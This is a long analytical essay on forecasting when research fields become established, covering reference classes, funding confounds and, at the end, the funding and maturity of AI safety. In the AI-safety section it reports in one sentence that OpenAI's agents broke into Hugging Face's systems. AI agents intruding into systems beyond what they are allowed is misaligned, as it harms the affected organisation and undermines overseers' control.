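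Both statistics can be true at once. Suppose that 1,000 English people and 1,000 people with tuberculosis moved to Madeira, and that 50 people belonged to both groups. Those 50 could all be among the 100 English people who benefited, or they could all be among the 100 tuberculosis patients who came to harm. The share of English tuberculosis patients who benefit could therefore be anything from 0 to 100%. In general, for an outcome A and two classes B and C, you cannot work out P(A | B and C) from P(A | B) and P(A | C) alone. The three figures must be consistent, but probability theory has no rule for choosing between the first two when the third is unknown.

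The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended judging a case by the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This is sensible advice, but each added detail can shrink the class, eventually to a single member, so someone still has to decide how many cases make a statistic reliable. There may also be no single narrowest class. If statistics exist for English smokers and for clerks with tuberculosis, a man may belong to both classes, and neither is narrower than the other.

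Many philosophers thought the reference class problem affected only frequency definitions of probability. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main interpretations either have the same problem or avoid it by giving no guidance. For example, someone who requires only that degrees of belief be consistent never has to choose a class, but can't explain why those beliefs are a good basis for action. Hájek concludes that probability is always relative to a condition. John Smith has one chance of benefiting given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his "real" chance.

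This removes the puzzle about which number is true, but Hájek concedes that the practical problem remains, because John Smith still has to decide which condition to rely on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that treating probabilities as degrees of belief instead of physical tendencies doesn't help, since people still need to know which objective facts should constrain their beliefs.

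### Forecasting from similar projects

Forecasters can do well by comparing a new project with old ones. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguish information about the case at hand from information about outcomes in similar cases, and argue that people give too little weight to the second kind. A building will be finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or storms. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance that at least one will occur may be high. They call the resulting tendency to underestimate completion times the planning fallacy, and note that scientists and writers are notoriously prone to it.

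Kahneman had seen this himself, as *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) recounts. He was on a team that was writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools and expected to need another 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same stage. The expert recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years, and he thought the present team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

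The expert's comparison class included the teams that gave up, which lists of famous fields usually leave out. But he was working from memory, so he may have forgotten some failures.

The method, now called reference class forecasting, doesn't require a forecaster to ignore the details of the new case. Kahneman and Tversky suggest starting with an intuitive estimate and moving it towards the average for the class:

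corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between such estimates and actual outcomes. Suppose a founder expects her field to take 10 years, the class average is 30, and ρ for founders' guesses is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 30 + 0.3 × (10 − 30) = 24 years. With a class that averages 15 years, it would be 13.5 years. The worse founders are at predicting, the more the corrected estimate depends on the class, and the more a badly chosen class distorts it.

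Kahneman and Tversky said in 1977 that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. Flyvbjerg later developed a practical version for the British transport ministry. He used 172 completed road projects, 80% of which finished no more than 32% over budget. Planners who want an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore add 32%, turning an estimate of £100 million into £132 million. They may add less only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than the planners of the earlier roads did.

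Roads suit this method partly because Flyvbjerg could test whether different types of project had similar risks before grouping them. He also compared percentages, which make sense for a cycle path as well as a motorway. Research fields might be compared in a similar way, by dividing the time each one took by the time its founders had predicted, but someone would have to collect those predictions.

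Having fewer cases also makes the estimate less certain. If the 172 projects were a random sample, the 80% figure would have a margin of error of about six percentage points. With ten fields, the margin would be about four times as wide. A ministry also makes many forecasts, so it can check them against results and correct the method. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once eases the problem and lets statistical tools minimize it, although they can't solve it for a single case. Someone forecasting one new field has only one case and may wait decades to learn the result.

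The method's advocates recognise such limits. Flyvbjerg admits that a reference class is harder to choose when a technology is new and unfamiliar, but says that most projects are new only to the people carrying them out. Kahneman and Tversky thought that some forecasts had little or no useful past experience to draw on. One of their examples was forecasting the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, which looks more like the forecasts people want for research fields than forecasting the cost of a road does.

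### The dispute over the "outside view"

Psychologists call forecasting from similar cases the "outside view" and forecasting from the details of the case itself the "inside view". The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo once encouraged people to use the outside view far more, but changed his mind about the term. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he complains that people now apply it to almost anything, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He lists one well-known model of AI timelines under both terms, and guesses that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involve a reference class.

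His concern is that weaker methods gain undeserved credibility from the good reputation of reference class forecasting. He writes that an analogy is like a reference class "with lower standards", since the sample can be small and the resemblance loose. By this test, the ten fields are closer to an analogy than to a reference class. Snodin says the times in his study are "definitely not forecasts" for a typical field, and suggests using them to forecast a particular field only if one thinks the ten are a good reference class for it.

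Rejecting every comparison would be worse. Someone who thinks no past field is similar enough has to rely on intuition, as the curriculum team did when it guessed 18 to 30 months. Even a detailed plan still depends partly on past experience, because a planner who allows five years for training the first researchers has presumably learned from earlier training how long it takes.

Kokotajlo accepts this, but he still favours reference classes and wants people to say which method they are using. One critic replied that misuse is a poor reason to drop a term, since people also misuse "truth". Another reader kept both terms, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without implying that either is better. The disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. Whichever word people prefer, citing the outside view to support an estimate of decades is a weak argument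 until someone lists the cases.

### Scientific pushback in the ten fields

The ten-field study shows how much the choice of one feature can change a forecast. Snodin and Kinniment counted a field as facing pushback if researchers or experts mentioned prestigious critics or resistance from the scientific establishment, and only the two unestablished fields met that criterion.

Raw frequencies would give a new field a 100% chance of success without pushback and a 0% chance with it, but there are too few cases to justify such extreme estimates. Laplace's rule avoids them by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so after s successes in n cases, the estimated chance of success is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The formula follows from assuming that, before any data, every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The same assumption gives a 95% range for the true rate.

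| Class | Established | Laplace's estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pushback | 8 of 8 | 90% | 66% to nearly 100% |
| Pushback | 0 of 2 | 25% | 1% to 71% |
| All ten fields | 8 of 10 | 75% | 48% to 94% |
| Pushback, but early prototypes | 0 of 0 | 50% | 2.5% to 97.5% |

The first two estimates are 65 percentage points apart, but their ranges overlap. The two imaginary cases make up half the weight in the 25% estimate. Adding one established field that had faced pushback would raise it to 40%. If researchers also found ten failed fields that nobody had opposed, the 90% estimate would fall to 45%, leaving a gap of 5 points.

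The last row repeats John Smith's problem. Early prototypes divide the ten fields into the same two groups as pushback does. A new field with prototypes therefore has a 90% chance based on that feature, but if it also faces pushback, it has a 25% chance based on pushback. None of the ten fields had both features when the researchers made this comparison, so the narrowest class is empty and the 50% comes entirely from the rule.

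The comparison also has a timing problem, because the researchers assessed the successful fields in the year each was established but the other two in 2020. A field that overcame years of pushback before becoming established would count as having faced none. Snodin also found a weak tendency for pushback to appear as other conditions for growth were met, so pushback may partly be a sign that a field has become prominent enough to attract critics.

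A fairer comparison would record pushback at the same age for every field, say ten years after its origin, and then follow what happened. The researchers recorded each condition year by year, so someone could try this with their data, but genetic circuits would drop out because the field was already established after five years.

The two fields with pushback could also still succeed late, as clean meat did. The younger of the two was 31 years old when the data ended. If success means being established by that age, clean meat counts as a failure. Seven of the eight fields without pushback then succeeded, and Laplace's rule gives a success probability of 80% instead of 90%.

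### Broad and narrow classes

Kahneman and Tversky illustrate the general trade-off with the example of a publisher who wants to forecast a book's sales. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. There is plenty of data on hardcover novels as a whole, but most of them are very different from the new book. They think books on the same topic may be the best compromise in this case.

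The data include too few research fields to match a new field on many features. Four yes-or-no features divide fields into 16 classes, which is more classes than the ten-field study has fields. Matching on all 29 conditions that Snodin and Kinniment recorded would divide fields into about 537 million classes.

The times of the eight established fields have a standard deviation of about 17 years. If that holds more widely, the average of four randomly chosen similar fields will typically miss the true average for their kind by 17/√4 = 8.5 years. The average of 40 more varied fields will typically miss the true average of the broad class by only 17/√40 = 2.7 years, but fields like the new one may have a different true average. By this rough calculation, the broad class gives the better estimate unless the two true averages differ by more than √(8.5² − 2.7²) ≈ 8 years.

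A forecaster with four similar fields can't measure that difference well, so she has to judge it from what she knows about how the fields work. This is also only the error in the average, and a new field could still be far from the average of even a perfectly chosen class.

### Safeguards against a convenient choice

Anyone who knows how long past fields took can choose comparison fields that suit a conclusion, even without meaning to. The average for three of the eight established fields can be from 12 to 38 years, depending on which three are chosen. The simplest protection is to write down the features that qualify a field for comparison before looking at any durations. This is difficult with famous fields, because most people already know, for example, that fusion power is an old field. One person could set the criteria, and another could apply them to a long list of candidates and look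 up the dates last.

It also helps to report several classes, including any that the forecaster tried and dropped. For a field facing pushback, the estimate is 25% from the two similar fields and 75% from all ten. Giving the narrow class twice the weight of the broad one produces about 42%, and equal weights produce 50%. The forecaster should choose the weights before the results are known, by judging how similar each class is to the field being forecast, since no theorem supplies them. Publishing the separate figures lets critics apply their own weights.

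Each feature used to group fields should have a plausible effect on how fast a field can be built. Pushback, for example, might slow a field by making grant panels reluctant to fund it and students reluctant to join. If so, pushback should matter less to a field with its own donors and plenty of recruits, and a forecaster should give the narrow class less weight for such a field. A futuristic-sounding name has no plausible effect on speed, so it is a bad reason to group two fields.

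Philosophers of science worry about their own use of history for similar reasons. Bolinska and Martin, in *The Tragedy of the Canon*, argue that philosophers collected their historical examples haphazardly, and that cases often became standard for reasons unrelated to their suitability. They propose using a case as evidence about a factor only if historians and philosophers can show that the outcome depended on it.

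One of their examples is Arthur Eddington's report that measurements from the 1919 eclipse supported Einstein's theory of relativity. Some historians think that Eddington, a pacifist who hoped to restore ties with Germany, threw out part of his data for ideological reasons. Others think he had good scientific grounds. If he would have supported Einstein whatever the measurements showed, no one can learn from the case how scientists should weigh evidence.

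The wave theory of light is a second example. In 1989 the philosopher John Worrall went back to the sources and found that the French prize committee had been more impressed by the theory's account of light bending around a straight edge, an effect scientists already knew about, than by its prediction of a bright spot at the centre of a disc's shadow. In the usual story, the theory triumphed in France because an experiment confirmed that surprising prediction. The committee members who believed that light was made of particles did not change their minds, at least for some time.

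The same test is useful for research fields. Clean meat had to wait decades for tissue engineering, so its history is reasonable evidence about fields that lack their basic tools but poor evidence about those that already have them.

This kind of scrutiny is in some tension with fixing the class in advance, because it can give forecasters an excuse to drop an inconvenient case. They can limit the effect by giving the estimate both with and without any case they remove.

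## Deliberately built, funded and grassroots fields

A forecaster might group past fields by whether anyone set out to build them and how much money they had. If planning or money speeds fields up, estimates based on fields that grew on their own will be too long for a new field with rich and determined backers. In many histories funders seem to have helped, but none shows how many years their help saved.

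### Planning and funding are separate

A deliberately built field owes much of its early growth to a planned effort by funders or organisers. An organic field grows mainly through discoveries, outside events and the separate decisions of many researchers. Casadevall and Fang (2015), in *Field Science*, suggest that fields arise naturally as information accumulates and scientists specialise.

Who funds a field is separate from whether anyone planned it. A few foundations or government agencies may support a field, or it may be grassroots and depend on many small donors or volunteers. A movement with small donors can plan its campaigns carefully, and governments sometimes spend heavily on a field that nobody planned. People tend to merge the two distinctions because the best-known examples of planning involve a large foundation.

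| | A few large funders | Many small donors, or ordinary academic grants |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly planned | Neoliberalism, American geriatrics, molecular biology, wild animal welfare science | Animal advocacy |
| Mostly organic | Fusion power, animal welfare science | Environmentalism, cognitive ethology |

Several of these placements are debatable. Foundations gave start-up money to virtually every environmental organisation created in the United States in the 1960s and early 1970s, although environmentalism is the usual example of a grassroots movement. Muehlhauser still considers it mostly grassroots, partly because large donors had almost nothing to do with the roughly 12,000 local events of the first Earth Day in 1970. Cognitive ethology researchers mostly relied on the usual academic grants, so theirs was not really a grassroots field. Bioethics and conservation biology don't fit any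 single cell, because planned efforts and outside events both mattered a great deal.

Large funders also differ in how much they steer a field. Henry Manne, who did more than anyone to organise law and economics, raised much of his money from donors who left the planning to him. One of them, the John M. Olin Foundation, learned about the subject from Manne and its own reading, and became by far the field's largest funder, with its own strategy.

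Different kinds of funder can also support different kinds of research. According to *Science Spawned by Foundations*, a history from the science-policy research centre CSPO, large American foundations before the Second World War concentrated on basic biology, while grassroots charities such as the March of Dimes paid for work on particular diseases. Comparing the two kinds of funder in that period would therefore partly be a comparison of basic biology with disease research.

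### Plans and lucky timing

Bioethics is probably the best example of cheap, effective field-building. Muehlhauser estimates that philanthropists and other early funders spent $10–20 million on it from the late 1960s through the 1970s. Rockefeller money helped start the Hastings Center, whose journal soon became the field's leading one. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students.

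The funders were also lucky. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left each doctor to interpret its ethical principles. Heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee experiment, in which researchers left men with syphilis untreated, then created demand for ethical advice that doctors were not meeting. Courts and government commissions turned to the bioethicists, who had been working on these questions for years.

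Robert Baker, a historian of the field, compares the United States with Europe. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their medical societies had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-rank authorities. Because the subject is the same in both places, this is good evidence that American doctors' neglect of medical ethics mattered, but weaker evidence about the effect of foundation money. To learn what the foundations added, we would need to know how bioethics would have done in America without them. Muehlhauser's impression is that it would have grown much more slowly, but he says this is hard to know.

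Neoliberalism grew from an explicit plan. The economist Friedrich Hayek persuaded supporters to spend decades cultivating academics, journalists and think-tank staff instead of chasing quick political victories. Because of this plan, the movement had an alternative ready in the 1970s, when high inflation combined with unemployment, and the collapse of the post-war currency system, discredited the dominant economic ideas. But the timing of its success depended largely on the crisis. If the crisis had come ten years later, the same plan might have taken 52 years to succeed instead of 42. The movement's ideas also happened to benefit big business and wealthy people, who could afford to promote them. Most new fields have no such patrons.

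Environmentalism grew quickly with much less of a plan. About half of the 30 leading American environmental organisations in one survey began between 1967 and 1973. One of the movement's greatest successes, the National Environmental Policy Act, was almost accidental. Senator Henry Jackson came up with the act in 1968, and the main environmental groups had virtually no part in its passage. The final version nearly left out a vague passage about environmental impact statements. Environmentalists later noticed that this passage let them sue government agencies, and courts interpreted it broadly.

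Animal advocacy combines small donors with planned campaigns, and its pace has varied greatly. It began as an organised movement in Britain in the 1820s and declined in the first half of the twentieth century. In the 1990s the activist Henry Spira and PETA campaigned against McDonald's. The movement won its first major corporate commitment from the company, and other chains followed. After fast-food companies adopted standards for stunning cattle before slaughter, American slaughterhouses went from widely failing those standards to generally meeting them within about a year. Members and small donors funded most of the movement throughout, so the type of funder can't explain the change of pace.

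These examples don't show that planned growth is faster than organic growth, or that large funders build fields faster than small ones. Most of these examples are also movements, whose speed depends more on voters, companies and courts than a research field's does.

Law and economics is closer to a research field, and its history suggests that funders may have backed a subject that was already easy to develop. Douglas Baird, a former dean of the University of Chicago Law School, recalled that "doing great work was easy" and that a major law review accepted articles he had thought of four days earlier. The subject was already entering the academic mainstream when the Olin Foundation began paying for programmes at elite law schools in the early 1980s. Olin and other conservative foundations gave it at least $4.45 million from 1985 to 1989. Conservative donors also spent millions on the regional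 law firms that failed to win important cases, so similar donors got very different results within one movement.

### Outside support in three life sciences

Animal Ethics compared conservation biology and animal welfare science, which had strong support from outside universities and grew large, with cognitive ethology, which had little such support and stayed small.

Conservation biology's first conference, held in San Diego in 1978, nearly did not take place because the US National Science Foundation refused a small grant for it. Bruce Wilcox, then a doctoral student, had applied with his colleagues. He recalls that the reviewers thought population biology had nothing to do with conservation and sent the money to wildlife and forestry specialists. Thomas Lovejoy of the World Wildlife Fund then paid for the meeting. The fund, two zoological societies and a private foundation also helped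 to create the field's professional society. Public money from the National Science Foundation followed this private support, and by 1992 the agency was running a $2.4 million annual competition for work in conservation biology.

Laws also helped. Agencies needed biologists to write the impact statements that Jackson's act required, and the Endangered Species Act of 1973 obliged them to use scientific evidence. Students could therefore expect to find jobs, and about 5,000 people joined the professional society in its first six years. Governments, especially the European Union, provided most of the money for animal welfare science, and charities gave relatively little. Rules requiring welfare assessments created jobs in that field too.

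Cognitive ethologists had no comparable source of work. They also presented their field as free of moral commitments to avoid controversy, and Animal Ethics thinks this is probably why animal charities didn't see it as relevant and didn't fund it. It is not entirely clear how little support the field had. A reader pointed out that several well-known researchers of animal minds seemed to have received money from independent institutes, and Animal Ethics replied that this was probably right.

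Outside money may explain the contrast, but demand for answers could equally well have produced both the funding and the growth. Governments had to decide which species to protect and how farmers could keep hens, so they needed conservation biologists and animal welfare scientists. They had no such need to know whether jays remember where they hid their food. Three fields are too few to separate these explanations, and the comparison is more about how large the fields became than how fast they grew.

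### Molecular biology from 1933

The Rockefeller Foundation's support of molecular biology is perhaps the most famous example of a funder creating a science. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the foundation hired the mathematician Warren Weaver in 1932 to lead its work in the natural sciences. Weaver believed that the tools of physics and chemistry could answer questions about living things. From 1933 he and his staff looked for researchers who worked across these fields and persuaded them to take up biological problems. The foundation gave large grants to the California Institute of Technology and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala. Weaver first called the programme "vital essences", then "experimental biology", and in 1938 coined the term "molecular biology".

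The foundation ended the programme in 1951. By then, according to CSPO, federal money had replaced the foundation's as the main support for basic medical research.

This is roughly what it means for a field to become self-sustaining, so 1951 is a reasonable date for the field's establishment. Counting from 1933, the field took 18 years to establish, the median for Snodin and Kinniment's eight established fields. On these dates, a skilled manager and one of the world's richest foundations built it no faster than is typical in that sample.

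Other dates are possible. *A report on scientific branch creation*, a forum post recommending an essay about Weaver, notes that scientists who moved into molecular biology in the mid-1940s still considered it a gamble. The historian Pnina Abir-Am places the emergence of the discipline in the 1960s, which would mean the field took about 30 years to build.

Abir-Am also doubts that the foundation deserves so much credit. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) summarises and extends her criticism. On this view, the foundation sped up the use of molecular methods across the life sciences but did not directly create the new discipline. It was one of the steadiest sources of money from 1930 to 1960, but that does not show that the foundation was important to what emerged in the 1960s.

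García Deister notes that private foundations such as Rockefeller were the main source of money for biological research in the United States and allied countries between 1907 and 1945. Nearly every biological field that formed or failed to form in those years could therefore have had foundation money. This leaves almost no unfunded fields for estimating how molecular biology would have done without that money.

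Half a century later, in 1984, the foundation used similar methods when it began a programme in rice biotechnology. It again chose strong laboratories and sometimes had to talk them into the work. Nobody had made a DNA map of rice at the time. Researchers completed one by 1988 and had genetically transformed the plant by 1990. By the time the programme ended in 2000, rice had gone from a marginal subject in plant molecular biology to the central one. But this programme enlarged part of an existing field, and its grantees could use tools that had taken biologists decades to develop. Its early success is at least as likely to be due to those tools as to the foundation's skill.

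### Wild animal welfare science from 2019

The charity Wild Animal Initiative launched in early 2019 to create an academic field that studies the welfare of wild animals. This attempt is useful because its organisers are describing it before anyone knows how it will end. They first tried to interest ecologists and animal welfare scientists in adding questions about wild animal welfare to their existing work. Funding from Coefficient Giving, starting in 2021, allowed the charity to offer grants, and hundreds of researchers submitted proposals. From about 2023 it focused more on the questions that distinguish the new field from neighbouring ones.

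By 2026 the funder reported broad interest in the field, but also that the field was "still almost fully dependent" on it for funding. Most of the projects it had funded had not published results, and few built on one another. By Snodin and Kinniment's definition, the field is clearly not established.

Seven years is too short for that to count as a failure. Only one of the ten technology fields, genetic circuits, was established by that age. A critic in the comments complained that after many millions of dollars the charity could not point to any animals that were better off. A former employee replied that some interventions, such as contraception for wild rodents, might be ready for wide use in five to eight years. They disagree about when the field will reach its goal, which could happen long after the field can support itself, or before.

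The charity's account does show where more money might not save time. After it awards a grant, a researcher may need months to recruit a student or obtain permits. Fieldwork has to wait for the right season, and busy academics take time to analyze and publish the results. Under its new grants, researchers will also have to work in sequence. They will learn what harms a poorly understood species, check that a measurement reflects its welfare, use that measurement in the wild, and only then test an intervention. Doubling the budget would let researchers take twice as many species through these steps at once, but it would not produce the first intervention any sooner.

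A single generous funder can also affect when a field becomes established. If Wild Animal Initiative doubled its grants, the field would grow but depend on the charity as much as before. It can become established only when universities and public agencies start to fund it, as they did for molecular biology. Early grants can make this more likely by producing results that attract other funders, but they might also delay it if researchers with a reliable funder see little reason to look elsewhere.

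### Money in the ten-field study

Snodin and Kinniment recorded whether each field had "risk-tolerant funding" in a given year. They defined this as more than $1 million a year, in 1990 dollars, from sources that accepted a fair chance of failure, usually governments. All eight established fields had such funding before they were established, some for more than ten years, and the two unestablished fields had it too.

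Every field in the sample had this funding, so the study can't show how long a field takes to become established without it. In seven of the eight successes, the funding first appeared between the field's origin and its establishment, and in Snodin's statistical models, it usually predicted that a field would be established within the next decade. But he warns that such funding is close to being part of the definition of an established field, because a field can hardly support itself without it. The two would therefore probably be linked whether or not early funding speeds up establishment.

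Funders may also choose a field because it is about to succeed. The US government funded quantum computing heavily after Shor's algorithm showed in 1994 that a quantum computer could threaten common forms of encryption. The algorithm also made the field more attractive to researchers, so comparing the years before and after the funding would attribute the algorithm's effect to the funding.

DARPA's funding may have saved the field of genetic circuits several years, or it may have arrived just when the problem had become tractable. The first working circuits came only three years after the funding, which makes this the most tempting example of a field that money sped up. But techniques for working with DNA had been improving since the 1970s, and researchers had recently gained much more data on the parts of cells.

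In clean meat, the order of events was reversed, since the field became established a few years after the Dutch government stopped funding it. Nobody would conclude that losing a major funder helps. But if the government had started funding the field in 2010 instead of stopping, collections of philanthropic and public successes would probably include it.

### How funders' choices distort the comparison

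Statisticians call this problem confounding. It occurs when something else, here a field's difficulty, affects both who gets money and how fast fields grow.

Suppose people propose 200 fields, 100 easy and 100 hard. Easy fields take 10 years to become established and hard ones take 30, regardless of funding. Funders can support 100 fields and prefer quick results, so they choose 80 easy fields and 20 hard ones. The funded fields take 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 years on average, while the unfunded ones, 20 easy and 80 hard, take 26. Funding therefore appears to save 12 years, although it has no effect on how long any field takes.

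Other funders look for hard problems that everyone else neglects. If 80 of the 100 fields they choose are hard, the averages are reversed, at 26 years with funding and 14 without. Funding then seems to slow fields down, even though it still has no effect.

The comparison is just as misleading when funding does help. In the last two rows of the table, funding shortens the time it takes to build every field by a fifth, so easy fields take 8 years and hard ones take 24.

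| What funders prefer | True effect of money | Average with funding | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy fields | None | 14 years | 26 years |
| Hard fields | None | 26 years | 14 years |
| Easy fields | One fifth faster | 11.2 years | 26 years |
| Hard fields | One fifth faster | 20.8 years | 14 years |

A 20% time saving looks like 57% if funders prefer easy fields, and like a delay of almost seven years if they prefer hard ones.

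The Olin Foundation backed a subject in which good work was easy to do, while Wild Animal Initiative chose one that very few scientists were studying. A collection that mixes such cases could therefore show almost any difference between funded and unfunded fields, depending on which kind of funder is more common in it.

Publicity adds another bias, because funders and their admirers like to tell success stories. The Rockefeller Foundation uses molecular biology as an example in its guide to starting networks. Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, credits the foundation with "almost singlehandedly rooting" the field in *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, a far stronger claim than Abir-Am would accept. The association also publishes *The Almanac of American Philanthropy*, one of the collections that Muehlhauser searched for cases, so the same bias probably affects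 his sample.

Right truncation can make a funder look fast even when its publicity is honest. If the funder that prefers hard fields lists all its successes on its twentieth anniversary, only the 20 easy fields will have finished, and readers will see an average building time of 10 years instead of the eventual 26.

### What a fair comparison needs

The obvious remedy is to compare funded and unfunded proposals from the same year. A researcher would take all the applications to found a new field that a funder received in, say, 1985, and use the reviewers' scores to compare those that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly missed it. Proposals with nearly the same score should be about equally promising, so a difference in how they turned out would mostly be due to the money.

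The researcher would then have to follow every proposal, including those that failed, and apply one rule for when a field counts as established. The rule would have to ignore grants from the original funder, because otherwise a field could count as established just for having received them. Rejected applicants also find money elsewhere, as the conservation biologists did in 1978. If many do, the comparison will understate what funding achieves, because part of the "unfunded" group will have been funded.

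If fields' times vary as much as those of the eight established technology fields, with a standard deviation of about 17 years, a study would need around 45 fields in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-year difference, by the standard formula. Detecting a five-year difference would take about 180 in each. Few funders are likely to have received that many serious proposals for new fields in a decade, let alone in one year.

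None of the studies of past fields comes close to this design. Nearly all of Muehlhauser's cases had funders, and so did all ten technology fields. Animal Ethics included only one field with little outside support, and chose it partly for its subject. The comparisons between countries, of bioethics in America and Europe and of psychology before it, keep the subject constant, but the countries differed in many ways besides funding.

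A funder could collect better evidence by drawing lots among proposals that its reviewers rate about equally. After five years, it could check how many researchers in the funded and unfunded groups were still active and how many had money from other funders. This would give results without waiting decades to see which fields became established, although early activity might be a poor guide to which fields last.

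## What each comparison implies for AI safety

Estimates of when AI safety should mature range from around 2020 to around 2060, depending on which past fields it is compared with. The range is wide partly because AI safety is hard to classify. Its start date is debatable, it has few funders, and it has grown unusually fast. It may already be an established field.

### Age, size and money

Snodin and Kinniment count each field from the first deliberate work on its goal. By that rule, AI safety could date from 2000, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began, or from 2005, when the Future of Humanity Institute opened at Oxford. Only a handful of people worked on the problem in those years. But the count for clean meat starts with one part-time enthusiast, so anyone who uses the ten-field study's times should probably accept an early date for AI safety too.

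Later start dates for AI safety are based on when money and universities arrived. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce AI risk, began in 2014. About a year later, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple who provide much of Coefficient Giving's money, gave the institute $1 million, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. In 2016, the University of California, Berkeley, opened its Center for Human-Compatible AI.

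The careers adviser 80,000 Hours reports that a few dozen people worked full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand by 2025. It puts the growth at 3,000% in eight years, or about 54% a year. It attributes some of this to public interest in AI and much of it to field-building, but it is not a neutral source, because it was urging readers to become field-builders. A narrower count, of staff at organisations devoted to AI safety, rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year. That count omits many university researchers who do similar work without calling it AI safety.

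Newer figures are harder to interpret. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026, nearly twice the 2025 headcount. It also says that BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, has reached more than 7,000 people, and that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If the whole field had just over a thousand people in 2025, either nearly everyone took a BlueDot course, the field has grown a great deal since, or BlueDot counts jobs more broadly. The last is probably part of the explanation, which makes the size of the field uncertain by a factor of perhaps two.

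AI safety has depended on very few donors for most of its history, but new money is now arriving, mostly from the AI industry. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, planned to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, after paying out $7.6 million in 2024. Model safety is only one part of one programme, and the money also covers disease research, jobs and protection against biological threats, so AI safety researchers could receive a small fraction of the total.

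Anthropic's founders could give more. All seven have promised to donate 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that at the company's February 2026 valuation the pledges would be worth $37.8 billion, nearly ten times everything Coefficient Giving has ever given away. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has also pledged 5% of its shares. Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety rather than global health or other causes.

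### Whether AI safety is already established

The number of groups seeking funding is the core sign of an established field that AI safety comes closest to meeting. Around 70 organisations were doing technical safety research in 2025, and more people apply to join them than they can take.

The case for calling AI safety an established field is that much of it would survive if Coefficient Giving closed. AI companies employ their own safety researchers, Britain and the United States have government bodies that test AI models, and safety papers appear regularly at the main machine-learning conferences. Companies also seek outside help. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two independent groups to investigate. By comparison, clean meat had about 30 laboratories and a few startups when Snodin and Kinniment judged it established.

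One of those two independent groups was Redwood Research, and its finances support the opposite view. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's leader, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy of all kinds, a projection that assumes Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan points out that the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' value.

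This matters because the definition requires diverse funders, and several funders whose fortunes fall together are less diverse than they look. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from the AI system Claude, but would have guessed higher. The 10% figure is weakly supported, but it can serve as an illustration. If four funders each had an independent 10% chance of ruin, the probability that all four would fail is 1 in 10,000, but if their wealth depended on the same share prices, it would be close to 1 in 10.

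AI safety is also less established outside a few Western cities. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money, although the country has more than 500 billionaires. A 2016 law places charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, which makes independent organisations difficult to fund. Technical research there continues to grow, but graduates who care about the subject have few options besides poorly funded PhDs.

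As for a clear identity, AI safety researchers share a worry more than a body of basic knowledge, and some of them think most of the field's work is useless. Transformer describes a separate community in which young researchers can find training and grants and publish their results without ever leaving. That gives researchers a strong social identity, but it doesn't show that they agree on the main problems.

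Whether AI safety is already established depends on where one draws the boundary. The broad field, which includes company teams, government institutes and university work on reliable machine learning, probably is. The independent part, which works on catastrophic risks and can criticise the companies, is not. It looks like clean meat in 2010, with plenty of enthusiasm and one funder whose departure could undo much of it. Company teams can't fully replace it under the definition, because they also depend on a small group of funders, the companies themselves. Coefficient Giving, the largest independent funder, evidently thinks the field still needs building, since its *Project Tailwind* is a 2026 call for founders to start new safety initiatives.

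Nine of the conditions that Snodin and Kinniment recorded typically appeared in the 20 years before a field was established. AI safety clearly meets six: funders who tolerate failure, a network of researchers, practical work, a prominent paper, a belief that success would matter greatly, and powerful people who want it. The other three are working designs, early prototypes and a sense that success is possible. Whether AI safety has them depends on how hard one thinks the problem is. A method that makes today's models follow instructions is a prototype if it contains some part of the final solution, but Yudkowsky and Soares would deny that it does. The field also has prominent scientific critics. Prototypes and a lack of pushback were the two conditions that separated the established fields from the unestablished ones, and they are among the conditions that AI safety least clearly meets.

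### What the ten-field curve gives

If AI safety is already established in the broad sense, it took about 10 to 25 years, depending on the start date, and there is nothing left to forecast. The following calculation applies only if it is not yet established in that sense.

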